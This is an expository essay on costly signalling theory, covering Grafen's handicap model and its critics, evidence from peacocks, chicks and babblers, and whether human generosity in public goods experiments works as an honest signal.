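| Size of signal | High type's profit (10 − s) | Low type's profit (10 − 2s) | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
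| 4 | 6 | 2 | Both |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | High type only |
| 8 | 2 | −6 | High type only |
| 11 | −1 | −12 | Nobody |

Any signal between 5 and 10 separates the types, because only the high type profits from sending it. At exactly 5 the low type breaks even, and at exactly 10 the high type does.

Now suppose that both types pay s. Each then makes a profit of 10 − s, so both send the signal when s is below 10 and neither does when it is above 10. No size separates the two types, so cost alone does not make a signal honest. Even a signal of 9, though costly, does not show which type sent it.

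A signal can also stay honest when its cost is the same for both types but its benefit differs. Suppose the signal costs each type s, and being taken for high quality is worth 20 to the high type and only 10 to the low type. If s is between 10 and 20, only the high type gains from signalling. Begging by chicks may work this way. A hungry chick gains more from a worm than a well-fed one does, so it has reason to beg harder even if begging tires them both equally.

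The economist Michael Spence had published a very similar model in 1973, about job applicants. Employers can't see how able applicants are, but they can see how much education they have. If education takes less able people more time and effort, employers can use it to identify the able ones, even if it teaches them nothing useful for the job. Grafen discussed economists' signalling models but thought the closest of them had little to offer biology, because buyers in that model pay the sellers, whereas a female's losses from a male's advertising are not payments to him. Penn and Számadó think he underestimated the resemblance to Spence's model, since his own model and Spence's depend on the same difference between types of signaller.

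The signal doesn't have to be honest every time. Suppose a few low types can produce it as easily as high types can. They will gain by sending a signal of 6, and choosers will still do well to reward it as long as most senders are high types. Grafen said such cheats impose "a kind of tax" on the signal's meaning. His example was harmless insects and other prey that have the bright colours of nasty-tasting species. Predators keep avoiding bright prey because most of it is nasty. If cheats became too common, predators would start eating it.

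### The dispute over waste

Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi and that signals can be honest only if they involve waste. Many leading biologists agreed. Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society, Dawkins revised his earlier criticism, and the handicap principle became the usual textbook explanation of honest signals.

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports what Zahavi proposed in 1977, that males adjust their displays to their condition, but not the claim that signals are honest because they are wasteful. Zahavi later argued that signals evolve through a special process, "signal selection", which favours waste where natural selection favours efficiency. In Grafen's model, however, males advertise at the level that brings them the most offspring. A long tail may shorten a peacock's life, but natural selection favours reproduction over long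 life, so it favours the tail if it attracts enough mates.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "waste". In the two-type example, a high type who spends 5 to gain 10 has wasted nothing. But if choosers could see quality directly, he could have kept the 5 without making them worse off. This is close to what Zahavi meant when he said females would do better with good males who had no long plumes. In that sense the signal is wasteful, and Grafen was right. In a stricter sense, waste means spending more than the result requires, as when a high type sends a signal of 8 to choosers who would have accepted 5. Zahavi's later theory depends on waste in the strict sense, and Grafen's model gives no reason to expect it.

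Penn and Számadó point out that Grafen's equations determine how much a male would lose by advertising a little more, not how much he has lost in total. Grafen got a positive total by assuming that the worst males lose nothing by signalling and that all other males lose something. This assumption may be realistic, but it doesn't follow from the signals being honest.

The same point holds in the two-type example if the costs are changed. Suppose the signal costs the high type nothing and still costs the low type 2s. A signal of 6 would cost the low type 12 and gain him 10, so only the high type sends it. The signal is perfectly honest, but an observer who measured its actual cost to the animals would find none, because the low type would bear a cost only if he cheated.

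Thomas Getty raised a different objection, which Fromhage and Henshaw (2022) explain using his example of two peacocks in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*. Each has 100 eyespots on his tail, but one male is of high quality and the other of low quality. According to a common summary of Grafen's result, one more spot should reduce the better male's chance of survival by less than the other's. Getty replied that this holds only if costs and benefits are added together, like money spent and money earned. In sexual selection they multiply, because a male has to survive to use his attractiveness. The relevant test is whether the better male gains more offspring overall from the extra spot.

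Getty's objection applies more to the common summary than to Grafen's full condition. In Grafen's example, fitness is survival multiplied by mates, and raising advertising from 1 to 2 lowers both the good male's and the poor male's chance of survival by 0.16. The signal can still be honest because this loss is a much smaller proportion of the good male's chance of survival. But biologists who test for honesty by comparing absolute losses could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

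Grafen argued that apparently free signals have hidden costs. In 1985 Magnus Enquist had modelled two animals that compete for food or territory and can each announce, at no cost, that they are strong or weak. If both say they are strong, they fight. A weak animal that claims to be strong may therefore have to fight a strong one, so it can do better to tell the truth. Grafen counted the risk of such a fight as a cost of the signal, and noted that this cost is greater for weak animals. *How online misinformation works* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the cost of producing a signal, as with the peacock's tail, and the cost that follows from deceiving others. The second kind may keep some sparrows from wearing false "status badges", the markings that show which birds win fights.

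Counting the consequences of lying as costs preserves the claim that honesty depends on cost, but changes its meaning. In Enquist's model, the strong animal gives nothing up to prove its strength, and the weak animal avoids signalling strength because of what would happen to it if it lied. Critics of the handicap principle make much the same point.

### From costs to trade-offs

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) generalised this criticism in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. In their model, a signaller asks for an amount z of a resource, such as food or matings, and a receiver decides how much to give. If the receiver knew the signaller's true quality, it would be willing to give an amount ẑ. The signaller benefits more from a larger amount, so honesty requires something that makes ẑ the best amount to ask for.

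Let B(z) be the benefit of receiving z, and T the effect that sending the signal has on the signaller's fitness. When benefits and costs add up, the signal is honest if T has the form

T = D − B′(ẑ) × (z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε) × (z − ẑ)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit and ε is a positive number. The second term cancels what the signaller would gain by asking for slightly more. The third ensures that moving away from ẑ in either direction is a loss. Adding B and T gives the signaller's fitness near the honest request:

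B(ẑ) + D − ε × (z − ẑ)²

D, the first term of T, is the effect of sending the honest signal itself. It can be a loss, zero or even a gain. It is the same whether or not the signaller exaggerates slightly, so it doesn't affect whether exaggerating benefits the signaller. Számadó and colleagues found that this also holds when costs and benefits are multiplied together, and applied their method to Grafen's model and to begging chicks.

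A signaller's loss is limited because they can give up signalling. In the two-type example, a high type would give up if signalling cost them more than 10. The cost of an honest signal can therefore affect whether anyone sends it, even though it isn't what deters cheats.

Fromhage and Henshaw defend a more modest version of costly signalling. They agree that signals are not selected for being wasteful, but argue that honest and costly displays should be common anyway, because animals have to divide limited resources between attracting mates and staying alive. Suppose success at each equals the units spent on it, and fitness is their product. An animal with 10 units does best by spending 5 on each, for a fitness of 25. One with 6 units does best by spending 3 on each, for a fitness of 9. If the poorer animal copied the richer one's display of 5, it would have only 1 unit left for survival,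 and its fitness would fall to 5. If the richer animal cut its display to 3, its fitness would fall to 21.

In this example the larger display is both honest and efficient. The animals are balancing survival and display, which each depend on the other to be useful, rather than giving up survival to prove something. Fromhage and Henshaw show that this balance can fail if each extra unit spent on survival brings much more benefit than the last. The best-off animals may then put their resources into survival and display less than worse-off ones. They also assume that bigger displays attract more mates, so their model doesn't explain why females came to prefer them, which was Zahavi's original question.

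Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, propose to replace the handicap principle with a theory of trade-offs. In their theory, signals are honest when cheats would lose more than they gained, and dishonest otherwise. They argue that even the physical limits that make some signals look impossible to fake depend on trade-offs. A toad's call, for example, may reveal its size because a small toad cannot make the sound of a large one.

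*Maynard Smith revisited*, published in 2025, still describes the handicap principle as having theoretical and experimental support. In the experiment it cites, which used blue jays, honesty persisted when the cost of signalling was high but disappeared when it was low. This is good evidence that raising the cost of a signal can keep it honest. It doesn't decide between the theories, however, because raising the cost of a signal also raises the cost of cheating. Raising s from 4 to 6 in the two-type example also keeps the signal honest, and it does so because of the low type's loss.

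Research on begging chicks fits the newer view better. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* explains that honest begging can have little or no cost if the cost rises sharply at the point where begging would become dishonest. To detect the cost, researchers may have to make chicks beg more than they honestly would, which is difficult because well-fed chicks don't beg voluntarily. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, report that there is little evidence of large costs in birds, and that theorists have shifted their focus from the costs of honest signals to trade-offs.

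Their own study of spotless starlings also shows that an honest signal may reveal little. Chicks begged more intensely the longer they had gone without food, but in wild nests, knowing a chick's posture and calls reduced uncertainty about that time by less than 5%. Begging reliably distinguished only very hungry chicks from well-fed ones. Grafen's model, in which females learn each male's exact quality, may therefore be a poor guide to how much real signals convey.

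Extravagant signals can be dishonest. In the model in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, both honest and dishonest signals evolved to exaggerated sizes. The honest signals were larger, but only because they also served as weapons.

### Does the peacock's tail fit?

The peacock's tail is the standard illustration of the handicap principle, but the evidence for it is thin. Zahavi argued from predators and escape but gave no measurements. Why Evolution Is True's *Sexual selection in ancient animals* (2012) mentions that peacocks with more eyespots get more mates. That would show that peahens respond to the tail or to a trait correlated with it, but Fisher's explanation predicts the same thing. If long-tailed fathers have attractive sons, peahens can benefit from choosing long-tailed mates even if the tail is unrelated to health.

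Two studies of peacocks, published in 2014 and 2016, count against Zahavi's statement that the plumes are obviously harmful to survival. Számadó and colleagues cite both among studies that failed to support the predictions of costly signalling, and Penn and Számadó, in their earlier history, listed them among studies that contradict the assumption that signals are very costly to produce. The results are less of a problem for Grafen's condition, which concerns how the cost differs between good and poor males. A tail that healthy peacocks carry easily could still be an honest signal, provided that sickly peacocks could not carry it easily.

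Comparing the survival of peacocks with large and small tails won't settle the question. Better males have larger tails in Grafen's model, so a large tail may go with good survival even though it reduces each male's chance of surviving. In his example, the best males survived slightly more often than the worst despite advertising far more. A more direct test would enlarge the tails of healthy and unhealthy peacocks by the same amount and compare how much each group lost in survival and gained in matings.

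Researchers have changed the size of ornaments in other birds. In 1982, for example, Malte Andersson altered the length of male widowbirds' tails. Számadó and colleagues say that this experiment and similar ones show that large ornaments are beneficial investments, not wasteful handicaps. But an average benefit doesn't show that the ornament is an honest signal of quality. For that, a longer tail would have to bring a greater net benefit to a high-quality male than to a low-quality one.

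It remains uncertain whether a larger tail burdens a low-quality peacock more than a high-quality one, and models can't settle this. Clifton, Braun and Abrams (2015), in *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments*, showed that the assumptions of the handicap principle could explain why males of some species have either large or small ornaments, with few in between. This gives some support to those assumptions, but others might produce the same pattern. In peacocks, there is better evidence for the peahens' preference than for the burden of the tail.

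## Whether generosity works like a peacock's tail

Generosity may not be an honest signal even if the peacock's tail is one. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue briefly that it is an honest signal in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. A large tail shows a peacock's quality because a lower-quality bird could not sustain one. They write that altruism is "by definition costly", so the same logic applies to people who compete to look more altruistic than their peers. This is one of two possible justifications they offer for competitive altruism. The other is that generosity is an investment, because others later reciprocate.

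Hughes and colleagues mention that a low-quality peacock could not bear the cost of its tail, but for altruism they mention only that there is a cost. As the two-type example showed, a cost that falls equally on everyone cannot separate good partners from bad ones. If a generous reputation is worth more than the gift costs, kind and unkind players both have a reason to give, and an observer learns nothing about who is kind.

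The missing premise is that giving takes less from people who have the quality it advertises, or rewards them more. This doesn't follow from the definition of altruism, which requires only that the giver lose something. The anthropologist Cronk made a similar point in 2005 about human signals in general: some honest signals take nothing from the signaller, and some of the losses signallers bear do nothing to keep their signals honest. For example, clearing the common drain may ruin a friendly villager's boots, but it would ruin an unfriendly villager's boots just as much.

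### Wealth

The premise is easiest to defend when the quality is wealth. Hardy and Van Vugt's £40 earner cannot match the £100 earner's gift of £50. Smaller gifts can also separate the two. If losing half your money hurts equally at any income, a £20 gift hurts the lower earner as much as a £50 gift would hurt the higher earner. Only the higher earner will then give £20 if looking rich is worth more than the harm the gift does to the higher earner but less than the harm it does to the lower earner.

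The signal is not perfect, because the lower earner could borrow the money. A £50 gift to the village is also evidence only that the giver has money, and doesn't show that he would share any of it with a partner.

Wealth also explains little of what happens in the laboratory, where players usually start with equal endowments. Hardy and Van Vugt's observers rewarded generosity even when they already knew each player's endowment.

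### Willingness to cooperate

Observers may instead take generosity as a sign that someone will cooperate with them. This quality matters most for competitive altruism, but it is harder to see why giving should cost cooperative people less. A £50 gift costs a loyal friend as much as it costs a cheat. Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki (2023) point out in *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* that earlier models assumed a difference in cost, and that the reason for one is unclear.

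The difference may lie in what the giver gains later. *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* (Lang, Chvaja and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 model by Roberts in which generosity honestly signals cooperative intentions because partners meet repeatedly. A cheat who exploits a partner at the first meeting loses the later meetings, and so never recovers what they gave to send the signal.

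Suppose each cooperator in a partnership gets 3 a round. Someone who cheats gets 5 in that round, and then the partner leaves.

| Rounds available | Total for a cooperator | Total for someone who cheats at once | Cost of a gift that only the cooperator would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Between 5 and 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 5 | Between 5 and 30 |

In a single round, the cheat can afford any gift the cooperator can, and more easily. Over ten rounds, a gift that costs each of them 10 is worthwhile only for the cooperator.

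The cheat in this example takes 5 when cooperating would bring 30, so this must be someone who cannot or will not wait, such as a villager who is about to move away. The gift therefore shows that the giver expects to stay, and a selfish person who expects to stay would make it too. That may be good enough for the partner, since such a person has reason to cooperate for most of the partnership.

A cheat could still profit by imitating the gift. If both partners know which round is last, the cheat can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, earning 32. Or he can exploit several partners in turn. Three of them would bring him 15, more than the gift of 10, as long as everyone hears about the gift but not the betrayals. So the signal stays honest only if people are about as likely to hear of bad conduct as of good.

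Richard Sosis, who has studied religious ritual, suggested that committed people perceive the cost as smaller. Some evidence from outside religion supports this. For example, blood donors think donating is less risky than non-donors do. This could explain why cooperative people give more readily, even when they will meet a partner only once. But a difference in perceived cost protects less well against a calculating cheat, who will give whenever the expected gain exceeds the actual cost.

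### A public good as a signal

*Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (Gintis, Smith and Bowles, 2001) builds the missing premise into a model of public goods. A group has n members, a fraction p of whom are of high quality, and each member knows only their own quality. Each can provide a benefit g to every other member. Doing so lowers a high-quality member's payoff by c and a low-quality member's by a larger amount, c′. The total benefit to the others, g × (n − 1), exceeds c, but a self-interested member would provide nothing without a further reward.

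The reward comes from alliances. Every member also chooses one ally from the group, who might be a mate or a political supporter. A high-quality ally brings the chooser h, and a low-quality one brings l. Members gain s from each person who chooses them.

In the honest equilibrium, high-quality members provide the benefit, low-quality members do not, and everyone picks an ally at random from the providers. There are n choosers and pn providers, so each provider attracts 1/p choosers on average and gains s/p. Honesty therefore requires

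c < s/p < c′

Providing the benefit then leaves high-quality members better off and the rest worse off. Choosers must also prefer high-quality allies, so h must be greater than l. Choosers lose a little by attending to signals, and this loss must be smaller than what they gain by avoiding low-quality allies. In a large group, that gain is about (h − l) × (1 − p).

In a hypothetical village of 20, being chosen is worth 2, and providing the benefit lowers a high-quality villager's payoff by 5 and any other villager's by 12. The table shows what a provider gains if only the high-quality villagers provide.

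| High-quality villagers | Gain from being chosen | Would a high-quality villager provide? | Would a low-quality villager copy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 8 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 4 | No | No |

Providing is equally costly in all three villages, but it is an honest signal at equilibrium only in the middle row. When high-quality villagers are very rare, providers are so popular that others benefit from copying them. When high-quality villagers are common, each provider attracts too few allies to make up for the cost.

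Gintis and colleagues also show that the signal can stay honest when c is zero or negative, as long as c′ still deters the rest. A cost to the giver is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for generosity to be an honest signal, so the argument from the definition of altruism fails.

Gintis and colleagues mention, but do not develop further, a variant in which giving costs everyone the same but high-quality members gain more from each ally. This variant fits better when the quality being signaled is willingness to cooperate. If an ally is worth 2 to a lasting cooperator and 1 to a cheat, a provider in the same village gains 8 as a cooperator or 4 as a cheat, so only the cooperator benefits from a gift that costs everyone 5.

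The model has some limits as an account of competitive altruism. Members either provide the benefit or don't, so nobody can outdo a rival by giving more. The model also has a second stable outcome, in which nobody gives and nobody pays attention to giving. Gintis and colleagues suggest that a group could escape it by chance, or because the helpful act at first benefited the helper directly or helped relatives. If quality is inherited, high-quality members will become more common as they succeed, which can eventually destroy the signal. To prevent this, something has to keep producing low-quality members. For example, high-quality parents might have some low-quality children.

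### Why the signal should help anyone

The honesty condition does not contain g, the benefit to the group. A member could satisfy it by burning money or picking fights, as long as this was easier for high-quality members. Gintis and colleagues acknowledge this and give four reasons why helpful signals might still prevail.

Their most persuasive reason is that people who do more for the group may also do more for an ally. A hunter who can feed the village can feed a family, and someone who defends the group against enemies can defend a friend in a quarrel. Choosers who prefer the most helpful signallers then get better allies, so the preference spreads. This argument depends on the model's assumption that people who help the group more also help their allies more.

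They also suggest that people may prefer whoever has helped them most. If the candidates are otherwise equal, the chooser loses nothing by following this preference. But this explanation of helpful signals relies partly on the kind of reciprocity that signalling was supposed to replace.

Helpful acts have another advantage: they can attract an audience, as gifts of food do. If only half of the 20 villagers notice a provider's gift, the provider's gain falls from 8 to 4, which is less than the cost of 5. Gintis and colleagues cite a study of the Meriam, Torres Strait Islanders whose young men hunt turtles for public feasts. Attendance at 54 feasts averaged about 175, far more people than would notice a hunter providing for his own household.

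Finally, groups whose members signal by helping may survive better than groups whose members signal by fighting or don't signal at all. Suppose each gift in the village with five high-quality members is worth 1 to every other villager. The five providers together give up 25 and create benefits of 95. This gives the village an advantage over its neighbours, but Gintis and colleagues did not model how such groups would spread.

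Gintis and colleagues don't claim that helpful signals always prevail over less helpful ones. Some Meriam men spearfish, which takes great skill and yields little food, and Kwakiutl chiefs on the Pacific coast of North America sometimes destroyed goods in competitive feasts called potlatches. The evidence that hunting works as a signal was also incomplete in 2001. Gintis and colleagues said the Meriam data matched the theory's predictions, but researchers had not firmly established whether hunting success depends on a hunter's underlying quality.

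### Gifts that help nobody

Van Vugt and Hardy tested whether people give in public even when the gift is useless. In their first experiment, 86 students each had £1 and could put any part of it into a group fund. If the contributions of three people reached a threshold, all three would earn a £1.50 bonus. The students learned that the other two had already given £1.55 between them. The threshold was £1.50 for some students, so anything they added would be wasted, and £2 for others, who could secure the bonus by adding 45 pence.

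In the second experiment, 72 students played in real groups of three. The threshold was either £1.50 or £3.50, which was more than the three of them had.

| Situation | Average gift in public | Average gift in private |
|---|---|---|
| Others had already secured the bonus | 53p | 21p |
| The student could secure the bonus | 69p | 62p |
| The bonus was out of reach | 45p | 13p |
| The bonus was within reach | 64p | 60p |

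Publicity raised giving by 32 pence in both cases where the money was wasted, but had no statistically reliable effect when the money was useful. This fits the paper's argument that a useless gift can reveal more about the giver than a useful one, since even a selfish student would pay 45 pence to earn £1.50.

The status ratings in the second experiment support the same conclusion. The highest giver in each public group averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale when the bonus was out of reach and 4.5 when it was within reach. Group members gained nothing from gifts made when the bonus was out of reach, though their ratings may have rewarded good intentions. The highest giver may also have stood out more in groups where the others gave less.

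These results show that a gift does not have to be useful to improve the giver's reputation, but they do not show that giving works like a peacock's tail. Van Vugt and Hardy did not ask observers whether they thought the givers were kind, rich or intelligent. They also did not measure whether givers had any of these qualities, or whether people with those qualities found it easier to give. They concede that publicity may have made students follow a norm of contributing, even when contributing was pointless. About half of the students gave something to the useless fund in private, which suggests that some had misunderstood the game.

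Even in public, the students gave 16 to 19 pence more when a contribution could do some good. If people gave purely to display waste, one would expect them to give less in that case.

### Paying to join other cooperators

Lang and colleagues tested the missing premise more directly by asking whether a costly signal attracts cooperative people and puts off selfish ones. In a registered report, they first asked 372 Czech students how much they would give to a public good at each possible average contribution by the others. They classed 171 students as cooperators, who roughly matched what others gave, and 94 as selfish. The other 107, classed as "tempted", matched small contributions but held back when others gave a lot.

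Each student then chose between two kinds of group for a five-round public goods game. In one, members would destroy part of their 40 crowns before every round to show that they intended to contribute. In the other, they would destroy none. The researchers randomly set the amount destroyed at 6 crowns for some students and 1 crown for others.

| Type of student | Chose to signal at 6 crowns | Chose to signal at 1 crown |
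|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 57% | 67% |
| Tempted | 46% | 70% |
| Selfish | 32% | 61% |

Selfish students were less willing than cooperative ones to pay for the expensive signal. The gap was smaller for the cheap signal, as predicted, but the difference between the two gaps could have been due to chance. Even the expensive signal was far from reliable, because almost a third of selfish students were willing to pay for it and 43% of cooperators were not.

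Selfish students were also more likely to object to the price. When explaining their choice, 30% called the 6 crowns a waste or an unreasonable cost, compared with 14% of cooperators. This supports Sosis's idea that the two groups perceive the cost differently, though some students may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

The signal was also cheaper for cooperators in money. Each crown in the common pot returned half a crown to the person who gave it. A student who would have contributed everything therefore lost only 3 crowns by destroying 6, while a student who would have contributed nothing lost all 6. The game thus met the condition that generosity has to meet to work like a peacock's tail, which makes the imperfect sorting more striking.

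In the games, students who had paid 6 crowns contributed nothing only 6% of the time, compared with 25% for those who had avoided the cost. But they earned no more, because the money they had destroyed cancelled out the gain from playing with more generous people. Students who had paid 1 crown earned the most.

In the follow-up study by Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, which used single-round games with Americans recruited online, the cheap signal distinguished cooperators from selfish players better than the expensive one. When the signal cost 2.5% of the endowment, 45% of cooperators and 20% of selfish players chose to send it. At 15%, the figures were 38% and 33%, and the difference was no longer reliable. A later experiment took the cost from a separate bonus, so that it was the same for everyone, and again only the cheap signal separated the two types. These results are hard to reconcile with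 the idea that a more expensive signal is a more honest one.

Lang and colleagues suggest that selfish players paid for the expensive signal because they expected to find more cooperators to exploit. Their data give this little support. In the one experiment where they asked players what they expected others to contribute, selfish players did not expect larger contributions with the expensive signal than with the cheap one.

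An expensive signal seemed to identify very committed people when groups competed for money. Players who paid 15% for the signal contributed an average of 83% of what they had left, more than any other players in that experiment. But only 29 of the 156 players offered the signal chose it, so the estimate is uncertain, and most cooperators did not choose it. When the researchers assigned players to signalling groups at random, those players contributed about as much as players in other groups (58% against 55%). This suggests that the signal in the earlier experiments attracted people who were already cooperative, rather than making people cooperative.

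All of these players signalled by destroying money, which is a purer test of cost but doesn't show whether gifts work the same way. Lang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fehrler and Przepiorka in which generous people had more cooperative intentions. In Barclay's experiment, by contrast, contributions to the public good did not significantly predict who would return a partner's money.

Field research also suggests that modest signals can be more convincing than extravagant ones. As Lang and colleagues report, Eleanor Power found in two South Indian villages that regular, inexpensive acts of worship predicted a trustworthy reputation better than spectacular ones. Villagers may see the spectacular acts as self-promotion. Regular worship is hard to keep up for someone who is insincere or about to leave, so repetition may do more than expense to keep the signal honest.

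### Whether babblers compete to help

The comparison between altruism and the peacock's tail began with Zahavi's Arabian babblers, and biologists disagree about whether the birds compete to help. For *Competition over guarding in the Arabian babbler (Turdoides squamiceps), a cooperative breeder* (2016), Dattner, Zahavi and Zahavi watched 12 groups for 637 hours. Each group had two adult males and one adult female, and some also had young. The dominant male guarded more than any other bird on 80% of observation days. He often took over from the subordinate male by landing next to him, sometimes with food, but the subordinate never displaced the dominant male this way.

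About a third of the birds that lost their post had held it for less than a minute, so they were unlikely to be tired or hungry. For more than half of the time, no bird was on guard. If the dominant male just wanted the group to have a guard, he could have taken the post when it was empty instead of replacing a bird that was already there.

Jonathan Wright and others had concluded otherwise in three studies published in 2001. As Dattner and colleagues quote them, they found "relatively little evidence" that babblers compete to guard, and reported that changes of guard rarely had any social context. They thought heavier birds guarded more because they needed less time to feed, and that a bird with a full stomach guards for its own safety. Giving babblers extra food did increase guarding.

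Dattner and colleagues reply that the link with weight appears only because Wright's team included young birds, which are light and guard little. In their own data, heavier adults did not guard more than lighter adults of the same rank. In five groups, the subordinate of the two males was heavier but guarded much less. They add that a guard is probably in more danger than the birds feeding below, as researchers have found in the related pied babbler.

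This is good evidence that rank affects guarding, at least where two males are rivals. But the researchers chose groups with two adult males, and most of them were competing for the same female. Babblers live in groups of up to 20, and competition may be weaker in other kinds of group. The dominant male also guarded more during courtship, which Dattner and colleagues regard as evidence of sexual competition. They say that guarding and takeovers fell again once incubation began. Neither fall was statistically significant, though feeding of the rival did fall significantly.

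Even if babblers do compete, the findings don't fit the handicap explanation of the peacock's tail well. A handicap works as a signal because low-quality animals can't bear it, but the subordinate males were evidently capable of guarding. When the dominant male was busy on the first day of incubation, the subordinate guarded almost as much as the dominant usually did. In four groups where the subordinate evicted his rival, his guarding rose from 1.7 to 3.9 bouts an hour with no corresponding change in weight. Dattner and colleagues conclude that the dominant male had been restraining him. Guarding may then be a reliable sign of rank because a stronger bird interrupts any subordinate who tries it, much as attacks by other birds may keep sparrows from displaying false badges of status.

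Wright's results fit the handicap principle better in one respect, since the principle requires a display that is easier for well-fed birds to keep up. However, the results don't show that guarding is a display. Dattner and colleagues call prestige an invisible "peacock's tail" that attracts collaborators and deters rivals, but they did not measure whether birds that guarded more attracted more collaborators or mates.

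### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with the peacock works best when generosity requires an ability that others lack. An unskilled hunter cannot provide turtles for a feast just because he wants to, and a poor villager cannot easily pay for a new well. Observers can therefore learn about the giver's skill or wealth from the gift, as a peahen may learn about a peacock's health from his tail.

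The comparison with a peacock's tail works much less well for willingness to cooperate, which is what people mostly look for in a partner for a joint venture. A sickly peacock can't grow a large tail, but a selfish person can decide to give, then stop once a partner has chosen him. The prospect of losing future partnerships might deter him, so his honesty depends on how long partners stay together and what people hear about one another.

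Players in a standard public goods game have equal endowments and a task that takes no skill, so their generosity has little in common with the peacock's tail. Competitive altruism could still operate, because players may reward generous contributors for helping, or choose them in the hope that they will keep giving.

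## Whether competitive altruism predicts contributions better than its rivals

Hughes and colleagues write that, according to earlier research, competitive altruism explains people's choices in simple public goods games better than rival models do. Checking this claim requires knowing what the rival models are and where their predictions differ. Researchers developed most of them for the anonymous game. Nobody can earn a reputation in that game, but contributions still start at about half the endowment and then fall.

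### Learning from one's own earnings

In payoff-based learning, players begin unsure how the game works and adjust their contributions by trial and error towards whatever has earned them more. This requires neither kindness nor an audience. Giving always loses the giver money in the standard game, so players give less as they learn.

Burton-Chellew and West worked out how fast this should happen. Players can easily miss the loss from their own gift when other people's gifts make their earnings jump about. The researchers therefore calculated each player's influence, meaning the share of the possible range of earnings that depends on the player's own choice:

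influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m × (n − 1)]

Here n is the size of the group and m is the marginal per capita return, M/n. In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. Influence is smaller when the group is larger or the return is higher, so contributions should fall more slowly in those cases.

To find out how pure learners behave, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people play a public goods game without telling them that it was one. For 16 rounds, the participants put coins into a virtual "black box" and saw how many came out, without knowing that other people's coins affected the result. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, most mentioned risk, gambling or investing.

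| Group size | Return on a token | Influence | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Ended just above 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Ended just above 50% |

Influence also predicted how fast contributions fell in the 237 published games. Influence mattered less when players could see what the others in their group earned, presumably because they could see that those who gave less earned more. The learning account even fits ten unusual games in which each token contributed returned more than one token to the giver. Giving everything was best for both the giver and the group in these games, but players began by giving only 66% of their endowment. The trend in their contributions was more positive where they had more influence.

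However, influence alone can't distinguish learners from altruists who are more patient when gifts do more good for the money. The formula is equivalent to 1/(1 + R), where R is the total benefit of a token to the other players divided by its cost to the giver. In the four-player game, a token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, so R is 2. Learning is hardest when R is high, which is also when these altruists would keep giving for longest. Burton-Chellew and West tested four versions of the idea that people persist when giving is more beneficial, and none fitted nearly as well as their learning model. The black box is still the stronger evidence, because its players didn't know they could help anyone.

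Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed some groups of players only the other members' contributions, some only their own earnings, some both and some neither.

| What players saw after each round | Fall per round (percentage points) | Groups with a statistically significant decline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | About 3.4 | 65% |

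Anyone who understands the rules can work out their earnings from the others' contributions. Showing earnings as well should therefore have made no difference, but it nearly doubled the rate of decline. Seeing the others' contributions had no statistically reliable effect compared with seeing nothing. Only 21 groups saw nothing, though, so the true effect could be as large as about 2 points a round.

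The same people also played one round with computers that contributed at random. No other person could benefit from their contributions, yet 82% of the players contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. Only 25% knew that the most profitable contribution in a single round doesn't depend on what the others contribute.

When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked players about their motives, 54% said they wanted to make as much money as possible. Another 28% wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, 12% wanted to help the group and 6% wanted to earn more than others. The list of motives didn't include wanting to look generous, so these answers don't show how common that motive was.

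### Replies to the learning account

The economist Colin Camerer was early to dispute the idea that generosity in these games is a mistake. In *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* (2013), he argued that evidence from different experimental treatments, cultures and brain research shows that people are prosocial. A 1988 experiment by James Andreoni also counts against the idea, because contributions recovered when the game restarted. Players who had simply learned that giving loses money should have kept giving little.

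In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained their participants more thoroughly before the game. The participants then gave more to humans than to computers, which suggests they cared who received the money. The researchers thought those who gave to computers might have been following a social norm.

Wang and colleagues reported that only 2.5% to 4% of participants still misunderstood the game, but two groups of critics disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, noted that 74% of participants in the second experiment failed a different question, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. Wang and colleagues had asked which contribution is most profitable when the others give a particular total. A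 player might know that giving nothing is best in that case without realising that it is best in every case.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that the study had no comparison group with ordinary instructions and noted that participants still gave a substantial amount to the computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

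Researchers in Munich tried a more direct remedy, telling about half of their 93 participants that giving nothing would earn them the most, whatever the others did, and explaining why. Over ten rounds, these participants gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.1 for those who read standard instructions. The difference was not statistically significant, although an experiment of this size could easily have missed a difference of two or three tokens. The amount given is more informative than the difference, because people who had just read that giving would lose them money still gave more than a third of their tokens.

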